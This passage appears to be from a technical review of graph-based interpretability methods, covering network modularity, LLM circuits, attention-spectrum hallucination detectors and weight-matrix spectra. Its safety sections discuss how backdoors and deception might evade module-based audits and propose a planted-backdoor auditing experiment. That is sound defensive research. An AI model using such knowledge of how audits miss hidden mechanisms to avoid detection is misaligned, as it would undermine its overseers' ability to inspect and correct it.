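The best-known attempt to measure modularity in trained networks, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), predates the current work on language models. Daniel Filan and colleagues trained small image classifiers, each with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruned 90% of the weights. They treated each network as a graph whose nodes were the neurons, including the input pixels and the outputs. The edges were the connections between adjacent layers, and the strength of each edge was the absolute value of its weight.

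They divided each graph into four groups by spectral clustering. This method places strongly connected neurons near one another, using eigenvectors of a matrix that represents the graph, and then groups neurons by position. As a null model, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled network. A network with no special structure would cluster better than all 320 of its shuffled versions about once in 321 attempts.

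Each row of the table below covers ten trained networks. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, and CIFAR-10 photographs of objects and animals. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

| Images | Dropout | Networks that beat every shuffle | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No | 7 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
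| MNIST | Yes | 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Without dropout, the result depended heavily on the images. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their own shuffles.

The effects are also small. With four groups, an n-cut of 2.00 means that about half of the edge weight leaves its group. In the most clusterable row, the share is 43%, compared with 50% for the shuffles. Although the networks passed a significance test against a null model, the paper describes them as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

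Shuffling all the weights in a layer is a fairly lenient null model, because it doesn't preserve the number of connections at each neuron. Filan and colleagues also tried shuffling only the non-zero weights, which preserves that number. Representative networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were still more clusterable than these shuffles, so the locations of the non-zero weights did not fully explain the networks' extra clusterability.

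Clusterability also seems to develop with learning. When trained on random images with random labels, networks that failed to learn the labels were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. When the dataset was made small enough for networks to memorise the labels, all ten networks were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled versions.

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to larger image classifiers. Six well-known models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions of themselves. Pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks were clusterable when divided into 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none was significantly clusterable with 2.

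The researchers also tested whether clusterability comes from separate computations. They placed two digits side by side and trained some networks to output the last digit of their sum. They trained others to name a single digit shown twice. Processing the two halves separately is useful for addition, and the networks that added were more clusterable relative to their shuffles. This is some evidence that the groups reflect what a network computes, but it is indirect because the researchers did not check whether each group processed one digit.

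### Structural groups and functional groups

A structural module is a group of neurons with strong internal connections, while a functional module is a group that does an identifiable job. Clustering the weights finds structural modules, which may not be the functional modules that the safety argument depends on.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether structural modularity implies functional specialisation. They built networks with two densely connected halves and gave each half its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could therefore specialise in its own digit, and in principle needed only one bit of information from the other half, which was whether its digit was odd.

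The researchers controlled the fraction p of possible connections between the halves. The modularity of this design is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)),

which falls from 0.5 with no connections to 0 when every neuron connects to every other. They measured specialisation by training a separate classifier to read each digit from each half, by removing a half and recording the loss of accuracy, and by checking whether a half's activity changed when only the other half's digit changed.

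All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4. At a Q of 0.4, p is 0.11, so with 25 neurons in each half, about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction were enough to mix the two jobs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version with 100 neurons in each half, found that two of its three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. A network with a Q of 0.35, about the same as for the two triangles, could have almost no specialisation.

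These are toy networks, and the researchers imposed the structure before training. A network that develops its own modules might do so because they are useful, so its structure and function could match better. But the experiment shows that a high Q alone cannot establish specialisation. Specialisation also depended on factors that the wiring graph leaves out, such as how closely related the two digits were.

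Researchers can group neurons by function instead of by wiring, but they then have to decide what makes two functions similar. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared eight definitions of similarity in 249 small networks trained on MNIST. Two neurons were similar under the four "upstream" definitions if they responded to inputs in similar ways, and under the four "downstream" definitions if they affected the output in similar ways. The paper then found the grouping with the highest Q under each definition.

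The upstream definitions mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream definitions, but there was little overlap between the groups from the two families. For example, two neurons might both respond to a loop at the top of a digit, while one raises the score for 9 and the other lowers the score for 4. An upstream definition would group them together, but a downstream one might not. An auditor who wants to know what a model detects therefore needs different groups from one who wants to know what drives its actions.

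Lange and colleagues also found that dropout increased modularity more than the other training methods they tried, although they had predicted a decrease. Dropout barely changed the number of groups but made neurons within a group near-copies of one another, perhaps because a copy can fill in when dropout switches a neuron off. They suggest that this might also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, the highest scores in the table above partly reflect duplicate neurons and are weaker evidence of a division of labour.

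### Modules in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for groups of weight matrices in Llama, its chat version and Vicuna. They used ChatGPT to list the cognitive skills required by each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, then pruned the models to estimate which matrices mattered for each set. In the resulting graph, two matrices are strongly connected if they matter for the same skills, so an edge represents shared use rather than the influence of one matrix on another.

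The groups of matrices had statistically distinct mixtures of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they relied on, the groups did not match standard categories such as memory and language. In a more practical test, the researchers fine-tuned only the group of matrices associated with the relevant skills and compared this with fine-tuning a random set of the same size, which is a good control. The matched group's weights changed the most, but training it had no clear advantage in accuracy over training the random set, and training all the matrices worked best.

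Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had much better results with smaller groups in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They recorded the sparse autoencoder features that were most active in Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, such as one asking for the capital of China. They connected features in adjacent layers if their activity correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining set of connected features was a candidate module.

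Some modules represented countries and others represented relations such as "capital city". Suppressing the China module and strengthening the Nigeria module made the model answer "Abuja" when asked for China's capital. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model gave the intended new answer.

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
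| Country facts, using only the single most influential feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The modules for country facts were also quite specific. When they were suppressed, the model still scored 93% on translation and 100% on the verb task. The verb modules were less specific, since suppressing them lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%.

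This is good evidence that groups of features can have an identifiable function and that changing them has predictable effects. It is much weaker evidence for modularity as a whole-graph statistic, because Deng and colleagues never calculated Q and they chose and combined some of the modules by hand. The graph may not be necessary for finding these modules. Two features that are active only on the token "China" have a correlation of 1 across the prompt, so a list of the features active on that token might contain much of the same module. The single-feature comparison shows only that several features work better than one. Comparing the module with an equally large set of features from such a list would show whether the connections help.

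### Circuits that several tasks share

If a model had a separate module for each task, the circuits for different tasks should barely overlap. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes selected in at least half of the examples.

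They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons. They estimated influence using both EAP-IG (the gradient-based approximation to patching described earlier) and an alternative called RelP.

A useful circuit should be specific to its task and consistent, meaning that the same nodes matter from one example to the next. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani switched off a task's own circuit, then the circuits for other tasks, and measured the loss in accuracy each time. The specificity gap is the difference between these losses, in percentage points.

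| Nodes | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. For instance, switching off the addition circuit might hurt performance on science questions about as much as switching off the science circuit. Neuron circuits were specific, but only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like the neuron circuits, so using more interpretable nodes did not solve the problem.

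A few general-purpose components explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Switching off components found in only one of two tasks' circuits usually damaged other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where switching off such components removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. This suggests that some abilities may be fairly modular while most are not, and a single Q for the whole model would not distinguish them.

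The circuits also depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. With heads and MLP blocks as nodes, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had one of 0.23.

Circuits can also differ within a task, as the resampling experiments showed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between the edges of circuits for variants of the same task. In one case, the task was entity binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which thing. One variant's circuit reproduced only 39% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's behaviour on another variant, while that other variant's own circuit reproduced 93%.

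Li and Subramani point out that sharing components between tasks may help the model. A component that retrieves information from earlier in a prompt is useful for many tasks, and reusing it could help a model generalise. On this view, the shared components are worth studying themselves, and it is a mistake to expect one module per task.

### Inspecting a model part by part

Filan and colleagues argue that modularity would help with transparency because analysts could inspect each module, then combine what they learn to understand the whole system. For safety, analysts might find the modules responsible for planning or deception and monitor or remove them without having to understand everything else.

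Modularity could greatly reduce the number of pairs of attention heads an auditor has to examine. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs. If the heads formed 16 separate groups of 64, only 32,256 pairs would be within a group, about 94% fewer. But the auditor can skip the other pairs only if little of importance passes between groups. The groups must also stay the same on prompts the auditor never tested, and have functions a person can identify.

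The evidence so far is not encouraging on any of these points. In the small image classifiers, about half of the edge weight crossed between groups. Weight measures influence imperfectly, so the groups could influence each other less than that suggests. But Béna and Goodman's networks lost their specialisation when only about a tenth of the possible connections between their halves were present, on a task that required a single bit to cross.

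Li and Subramani's results imply a tradeoff for an auditor. A circuit of heads and MLP blocks is stable enough to inspect, but removing it to disable a dangerous ability would probably damage many harmless ones. A neuron circuit is a more precise target, but an auditor who studied every neuron in it would see about 4% of the neurons that matter on a typical prompt.

Whole-graph groups are also poorly suited to finding a small hidden mechanism such as a backdoor. If a backdoor has fewer internal edges than the resolution limit, maximising Q might merge it into a larger group with a harmless function. Its trigger and harmful response could also be in different groups, so that neither looks suspicious alone.

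Developers could train models to be modular. Filan and colleagues tried this with small networks by adding a penalty to the training objective. In the pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut for 12 groups from 7.11 to 5.51, which means that the share of edge weight leaving a group fell from about 59% to 46%. The groups were better separated, but almost half of the weight still crossed between them, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Starting training with clustered weights did not reduce accuracy, but it worked much less well in convolutional networks than in simpler ones.

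Training for a score can also improve the score without improving the property it is supposed to measure. A network could lower its n-cut by making redundant copies of neurons, as Lange and colleagues found with dropout, or by forming two well-separated halves that each do part of every task. Developers who want functional modules should probably reward specialisation directly.

A usable decomposition must pass tests beyond Q. Researchers should fix the groups using one set of prompts and check that they recur on another. Removing a group should damage its supposed function more than other functions, and more than removing a random set of the same size and component mix does. Li and Subramani used a control of this kind to show that circuits matter for their tasks, and it would work just as well for groups found by community detection. Researchers should also try blocking only the connections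 between groups, as with single heads.

The most direct test of the safety argument would be to plant a backdoor in a model and have three teams of auditors look for it. One team would receive the model divided into groups by community detection, another would receive random groups of the same sizes, and the third would search for individual features. If the first team did not find the backdoor more often or faster than the others, the division would have no practical value for this purpose, even if its Q were high.

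## Spectra of attention graphs and weight matrices

Modularity and the small-world index each reduce a graph to one number. A spectrum is a list of numbers, so it could keep more of the graph's structure. Researchers have used the spectra of attention graphs to detect hallucinations and the spectra of weight matrices to judge how well a model has trained. Both uses work to some extent, but each number in the best-known attention spectrum describes only a single token.

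### Eigenvalues and the graph Laplacian

Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix gives another list. For certain lists, called eigenvectors, the result is the same list multiplied by a constant, called an eigenvalue. The matrix's spectrum is the set of its eigenvalues.

Researchers usually calculate a graph's spectrum from its Laplacian,

L = D − A,

where A contains the edge weights and D is a diagonal matrix containing each node's degree. Suppose each node i has a value fᵢ. In an undirected graph,

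fᵀLf = sum over edges of wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

which is small when connected nodes have similar values. Since squares are never negative, neither are the eigenvalues. The smallest is always zero, because the sum is zero when every node has the same value. If the graph consists of two unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own value, so there is a second zero. The number of zeros always equals the number of pieces.

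The six-node graph of two triangles shows how the spectrum changes with the wiring.

| Graph | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Two triangles joined by C–D | 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3, 4.56 |
| The joined graph after A–E and B–F replace A–B and E–F | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 5 |

The second-smallest eigenvalue is small when the graph is close to splitting into disconnected parts. It is 0.44 when a single edge joins the triangles and rises to 1 after the rewiring. For the joined triangles, its eigenvector gives A and B the value 1, C 0.56, D −0.56, and E and F −1, so the signs separate the two groups. Spectral clustering uses eigenvectors in this way to find groups.

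A classical result, the Cheeger inequality, makes the link to bottlenecks precise. To find a graph's conductance, φ, take a group of nodes and divide the weight of the edges leaving it by the total degree of the group or of the remaining nodes, whichever is smaller. The conductance is the lowest value that any group gives. If λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, which rescales each edge by the degrees of its ends, then

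φ²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2φ.

For the joined triangles, φ is 1/7, so λ₂ must be between 0.01 and 0.29; its actual value is 0.20. Any graph with a very small λ₂ has a bottleneck.

These results require an undirected graph, but attention in a language model is directed, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Detecting hallucinations from attention

Each attention head produces an attention map, a table with one row per token. Each row lists the shares of that token's attention that go to itself and to each earlier token, which add up to 1. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) treated each map as a weighted, directed graph whose nodes are tokens. They suspected that hallucinations might occur when a bottleneck disrupts the flow of information through a model, and earlier work had linked the graph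 Laplacian to bottlenecks.

LapEigvals calculates a Laplacian for every head in every layer and keeps the 5 to 100 largest eigenvalues of each. It then compresses these numbers and feeds them to logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each input. Its training data were answers that another language model had labelled as correct or hallucinated.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

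| Features from each head | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenvalues (LapEigvals) | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| Eigenvalues of the attention map itself | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.850 |
| Log-determinant of the attention map | 0.842 | 0.789 | 0.848 |

Across six datasets and three models, LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations. LapEigvals and the other methods lost about the same amount of performance when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Using every layer worked better than using the best single layer, so the signal is spread across layers.

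### Why each eigenvalue belongs to one token

An attention map has only zeros above its diagonal, because no token attends to a later one. A matrix like this is called triangular, and its eigenvalues are simply the entries on its diagonal. To see why, note that the eigenvalues of a matrix M are the values of λ for which the determinant of M − λI is zero. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

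det(M − λI) = (m₁₁ − λ)(m₂₂ − λ) … (mₙₙ − λ),

which is zero exactly when λ equals one of the mᵢᵢ.

Since D has entries only on its diagonal, the Laplacian D − A is triangular too. LapEigvals sets dᵢ, the degree of token i, to the average attention that the token receives from itself and all later tokens. For a text of n tokens, the eigenvalue for token i is therefore

λᵢ = dᵢ − aᵢᵢ, with dᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + … + aₙᵢ) / (n − i + 1).

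Each eigenvalue is a token's average received attention minus its attention to itself. The 2025 paper already used the triangular shape to avoid a slow calculation. In 2026 a team with the same lead author, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, pointed out what the eigenvalues measure. (Their paper prints the divisor as n − i, which would be zero for the last token. The 2025 definition avoids this.)

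Suppose a head has the following attention map for four tokens.

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | | | |
| From token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| From token 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| From token 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average received | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Minus attention to itself | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Eigenvalue | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

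If the third row becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and the fourth becomes (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3), token 3 attends most to token 2 instead of token 1, and half of token 4's attention goes to token 1. But each column's average and the diagonal are unchanged, so the eigenvalues are still −0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.

This spectrum doesn't measure how well connected the graph is. Some of its values are negative, which cannot happen in an undirected graph. The last eigenvalue is always zero because no other token attends to the last token, so the number of zeros no longer equals the number of disconnected pieces. The Cheeger inequality, which relates eigenvalues to bottlenecks in a graph, doesn't apply either, so it can't explain what LapEigvals detects.

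The derivation also probably explains LapEigvals' advantage in the TriviaQA table. The eigenvalues of the attention map itself are each token's attention to itself, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms, so both of these measures include only tokens' attention to themselves. LapEigvals also includes the attention that tokens receive from other tokens.

### Attention sinks and SinkProbe

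In most heads, a few tokens, called attention sinks, receive far more attention than their meaning seems to justify. The most common sink is the marker that opens the text. Sinks may be useful to a model, since a head with nothing relevant to copy still has to put its attention somewhere, but they also leave less attention for the rest of the prompt.

A token's sink score is the average attention it receives, so each Laplacian eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention. SinkProbe, a detector by Binkowski and colleagues (2026), uses the sink scores without subtracting self-attention. It sorts the scores in each head and gives the largest few to logistic regression.

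The subtraction matters most for the first token, which can attend only to itself. Its self-attention is 1, so its eigenvalue is at most zero. In the four-token example, token 1 has the highest sink score, 0.6, but the lowest eigenvalue, −0.4. A method that keeps only the largest eigenvalues can therefore discard the strongest sink, whereas SinkProbe keeps it.

The researchers tested SinkProbe on seven datasets and four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. It had the highest AUROC of the seven methods in 23 of the 28 combinations. Most margins were small, with a median of about 1%. With Llama-3.2-3B on the HaluEval questions, for example, SinkProbe scored 0.847 and the next-best method scored 0.846, but both scores varied by almost 0.01 between test runs. Its worst result was on a set of maths problems, where it scored 0.757 and the log-determinants scored 0.809.

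Compared with LapEigvals alone, SinkProbe did better in 26 of the 28 combinations, so the received attention on its own was more useful than the eigenvalue that contains it. For hallucination detection, describing the features as a graph spectrum gave no advantage over a simple average for each token.

A sparse version of the classifier, trained to use few features, performed comparably with only 1% to 4% of these averages. For Llama-3.2-3B, it kept 38 of 6,720 features on school maths problems and 204 on factual questions. This supports the view that a few components carry most of the useful information. However, such a classifier tends to keep only one of a group of similar features, so the discarded heads may also contain the signal. Another ranking method spread importance across more features, although its top features largely matched those the sparse classifier kept.

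A sink's contribution to a head's output also depends on its value vector, the list of numbers that the head copies from that token. If the vector is small, the sink has little effect even when it receives most of the attention. The classifier relied most on sinks with large value vectors, which suggests that the relevant sinks change the model's computation. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and the evidence is correlational because nobody altered the sinks to see whether the number of hallucinations changed.

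Text length could also explain part of the result. LapEigvals averages the attention a token receives so that the values won't depend on length, but they still do. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the first token's average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52 in a four-token text and 0.05 in a 100-token text. So if a model's false answers tend to be longer than its true ones, length alone will make sink scores help to separate them. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, found that controlling for length lowered the AUROC of spectral features by up to 0.28. They also cite a finding that simple rules based on length can match complex detectors under standard automatic evaluation. LapEigvals and SinkProbe therefore need to be compared with a detector that uses only length.

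### Symmetrised graphs and singular values

Other attention detectors use spectra that do not reduce to single tokens. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), a method for catching errors when a model calls external tools, makes the attention graph undirected, combines the heads in each layer into one graph, and then calculates an ordinary Laplacian. The results about pieces and bottlenecks therefore apply again.

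We can symmetrise the two four-token maps by replacing the two weights between each pair of tokens with their average. The Laplacian eigenvalues are then 0, 0.41, 0.61 and 0.97 for the original map and 0, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.98 for the altered one. The rewiring now changes the spectrum, but only slightly.

*CHORD* (2026), which tests whether detectors trained on one model work on another, includes a method named LapEigvals that differs from the 2025 method of the same name. The *CHORD* version symmetrises the attention and keeps the smallest eigenvalues above zero, while the 2025 method keeps the largest eigenvalues from a directed graph. The results for the *CHORD* version are therefore not evidence for or against the 2025 method.

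Symmetrising an attention matrix discards information about the direction of its connections. Dahlem and colleagues show that a statistic based only on the matrix's symmetric part, or only on its singular values, stays the same if every connection reverses direction. The singular values of a matrix A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and they measure how much A stretches the lists of numbers it multiplies. The lost information may not matter much for detecting hallucinations, since Dahlem and colleagues found that most of the signal was in the symmetric part in models of the usual text-generating type.

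They include LapEigvals among the methods with this limit, but that doesn't fit the method's 2025 definition. If we reverse every connection in the four-token example and recalculate the Laplacian, the eigenvalues change from −0.4, −0.1, −0.1 and 0 to 0, 0.1, 0.03 and −0.05.

Attention sinks also distort singular values. If all 100 tokens in a text give all their attention to the first one, the head has the same output at every position, so it passes on no information about how the tokens differ. Yet the largest singular value of its attention matrix is √100 = 10, whereas it would be 1 if every token received the same total attention. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each token by the attention it receives. The largest corrected value is always 1 and corresponds to a pattern with no differences between tokens. The remaining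 values measure how much of the difference between tokens the head can preserve.

Dahlem and colleagues derived almost the same correction in a different way. They divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of its total. The squared singular values of the resulting matrix are exactly the corrected spectrum of Viganò and colleagues, so reversing every connection does not change these singular values either.

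Viganò and colleagues compare one head that sends nearly all its attention to a sink with another that has a strong sink but still moves information between tokens. Uncorrected spectra gave the two heads similar scores, while the corrected spectrum scored the second much higher. They also had a model copy strings of digits that were either all zeros or all zeros except for a single 1. As the strings grew longer, the model's output probabilities for the two types became nearly identical, but a score based on the corrected spectrum still differed between them. This is some evidence that attention spectra contain information that the output probabilities lack.

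Dahlem and colleagues' results suggest that such scores are hard to interpret on their own. Hallucinations were associated with bottlenecked attention in HaluEval, but with attention that was spread too thinly in the medical dataset MedHallu. After controlling for length, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.84, but a user would need labelled examples to know whether a high or a low value indicated a hallucination.

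A bottleneck can also be part of how a head normally works. If every token attends equally to all earlier tokens, the conductance is at least 1/5 however long the text is. If each token attends only to the last w tokens in a text of n tokens, the conductance shrinks roughly in proportion to w/n. A head that attends only to nearby tokens will therefore have a bottleneck in any long text, whether the answer is true or false.

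### Heavy tails in weight matrices

Spectra of a model's weights do not depend on a prompt. Researchers take a weight matrix W, calculate the eigenvalues of WᵀW and look at how they are distributed. Before training, when the weights are random and independent, the eigenvalues of a large matrix fall within a predictable range. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and some eigenvalues become much larger than the rest. The upper part of the distribution often resembles a power law,

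p(λ) ∝ λ^(−α),

where a smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. When α is 2, eigenvalues around 100 are a hundredth as common as those around 10. When α is 4, they are a ten-thousandth as common.

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built a theory and a software tool, WeightWatcher, on this observation. In 2021, with Tongsu Peng, they used such measures to compare the quality of published models without any training or test data, which would help someone choosing between models whose training data is secret. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) summarise the findings of this research in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*. Among models with similar architectures, the better-trained ones tend to have a lower average α, and within a model, layers with a high α tend to need more training.

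Estimating α is difficult, however. A common formula, the Hill estimator, uses the k largest eigenvalues and compares each with the next one down the list:

α = 1 + k / [sum of ln(λ/λ₀) over the k largest],

where λ₀ is that next eigenvalue. Suppose the four largest eigenvalues are 16, 8, 4 and 2. With k = 3, the estimate is 1 + 3/4.16 = 1.72. With k = 2, it is 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. The matrix has not changed, only the researcher's choice of where the tail begins. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting power laws is inherently hard, and researchers in this area do not all use the same method.

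Their main criticism concerns the shape of the matrix. If W has m rows and n columns, all filled with independent random numbers of average squared size 1, then for large matrices the eigenvalues of WᵀW/n lie approximately between

(1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ = m/n.

For a square matrix, the range is 0 to 4. The last layer of one standard image classifier has 512 rows and 100 columns, which gives a range of 1.6 to 10.6. If its entries were random, its largest eigenvalue would be about seven times its smallest, while a square matrix would have some eigenvalues close to zero. The narrower distribution gives a higher estimated α, so the layer can look poorly trained just because of its shape. Matrix shape therefore confounds α in the same way that size confounds other graph statistics.

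To remove the bias, Hu and colleagues cut every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pool the blocks' eigenvalues before estimating α. They tested this mainly by using α to decide how much to prune each layer. With 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights removed, the correction lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4, and a similar test on LLaMA-13B lowered it from 2,029 to 414. Even with the correction, the pruned models still predict text very poorly.

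Pruning is an indirect test of whether α measures quality. Hu and colleagues also report that models trained with their method have exponents that are lower and vary less across layers, which they interpret as a sign of good training. But the method uses the exponents to adjust training, so this change is not independent evidence that the models are better.

Even an accurate exponent cannot show what a layer has learned. Swapping two rows of a weight matrix W leaves the eigenvalues of WᵀW unchanged, but it sends two neurons' signals to the wrong places and could ruin the model. An exponent may help tell a well-trained model from a badly trained one, but it is much less likely to distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one if both are equally well trained.

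### Brain eigenmodes and mechanism

Neuroscientists have argued about whether a good spectral fit shows what produces the data. Their dispute concerns eigenmodes, which are eigenvectors calculated from the brain's structure. Researchers can describe a map of brain activity as a weighted sum of eigenmodes, just as any movement of a violin string is a mixture of its natural patterns of vibration.

Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric constraints on human brain function*, compared how well two sets of patterns could reconstruct maps of brain activity. Geometric modes depend only on the shape of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Connectome modes are eigenvectors of the Laplacian of a wiring graph estimated from scans. Using scans of 255 people, the researchers rebuilt the activity maps from a limited number of modes and correlated the results with the real maps. About 100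 geometric modes gave a correlation of at least 0.80. Geometric modes fitted better than connectome modes, and Pang and colleagues concluded that shape may constrain brain activity more fundamentally than the complex wiring between regions.

The comparison depended on how the wiring graph was built. The original graph recorded only whether each connection was present or absent. Mansour L., Behjat and colleagues (2024), in *Eigenmodes of the brain*, built a new graph for the same people that kept the strength of each connection and corrected known errors in fibre tracing. The table gives the average accuracy over different numbers of modes.

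| Modes | At rest | During tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 75.5% | 83.1% |
| Connectome, Pang and colleagues' graph | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| Connectome, Mansour L. and colleagues' graph | 74.8% | 84.0% |

With the better graph, geometry's advantage almost disappeared at rest and slightly reversed during tasks. Mansour L. and colleagues consider the remaining differences too small to show that either explanation is better.

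In *Commentary on Pang et al. (2023) Nature*, Faskowitz, Moyer and colleagues (2023) rotated the activity maps so that the activity was in the wrong places. The geometric modes fitted the rotated maps about as well as the real ones. Modes from a sphere and from randomly generated bulbous shapes also fitted the real maps about as well as the cortex's own modes. The modes may therefore fit any smooth pattern, whatever produced it.

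Pang, Aquino and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to: Commentary on Pang et al.*, objected to both tests. Rotating a map on a sphere mostly moves activity between modes of similar wavelength, so the total fit stays nearly the same by construction. When they used random maps that kept only the real maps' local smoothness, the modes fitted the real maps better than the random ones. They also argued that a sphere is a fair approximation of a cortex at large scales, and reported that modes from the shapes of an armadillo, a horse and a dragon fitted less well.

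The reply shows that the fit isn't completely generic. But the random maps probably had less large-scale structure than the real ones. If so, a sphere's modes might have passed the same test. As with small-world graphs, the result depended largely on the choice of null model.

Connectome modes have a similar problem. In *Does Connectome Harmonic Analysis pass the Spin Test?*, Vock, Grigis and colleagues rotated modes from Mansour L. and colleagues' improved graph, using a method designed to avoid some flaws of the original rotation test. With 100 modes or fewer, rotation did not sharply reduce accuracy, and 6% to 37% of the rotated sets were not significantly worse than the real one. They take this as evidence that the fit does not depend on anatomy. This evidence is fairly weak because most rotated sets were significantly worse, and the conclusion no longer held with 200 or more modes.

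Simulations provide a more direct test, because the researcher knows what produced the activity. *Structural Eigenmodes of the Brain to Improve the Source Localization of EEG* simulated epileptic seizures spreading through a wiring graph. Reconstructing the seizures still took fewer geometric modes than connectome modes. The geometric modes also explained slightly more of the activity, so a researcher who inferred the mechanism from the better fit would have chosen the wrong one.

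Both mechanisms may be real but matter at different timescales. *Modeling the influences of non-local connectomic projections on geometrically constrained cortical dynamics* (Maran, Müller and Fulcher, 2026) simulated waves spreading across a sheet of brain tissue, then added fast connections between distant points. The connections strongly changed the response to a stimulus over a few milliseconds but had little effect on spontaneous activity over several seconds. The scans in the original study measure slow activity, so they may be poor at detecting the effect of specific connections.

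Hallucination detectors raise the same difficulty. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, LapEigvals had an AUROC of 0.878 and SinkProbe 0.890. A detector that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the answer scored 0.879, and one based on the topological distance between prompt and answer scored 0.881. These detectors were designed around different explanations of hallucination, including bottlenecks, attention sinks and answers that lose touch with the prompt. The scores are too close to show which explanation is correct. To find out, Binkowski and colleagues suggest changing how sinks form, for instance by switching off certain heads, and checking whether the model hallucinates less without getting worse at its other tasks.

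## Detecting reasoning errors from attribution graphs

Attention maps show which tokens a model draws information from, but not what its MLPs do with that information. Attribution graphs include the MLPs' features, so they may contain more evidence of how a mistake arises. Several research groups have trained classifiers to recognise wrong answers from statistics of these graphs. Many of them combine whole-graph statistics with more local ones, so it should be possible to compare the two on the same data.

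### One graph for each reasoning step

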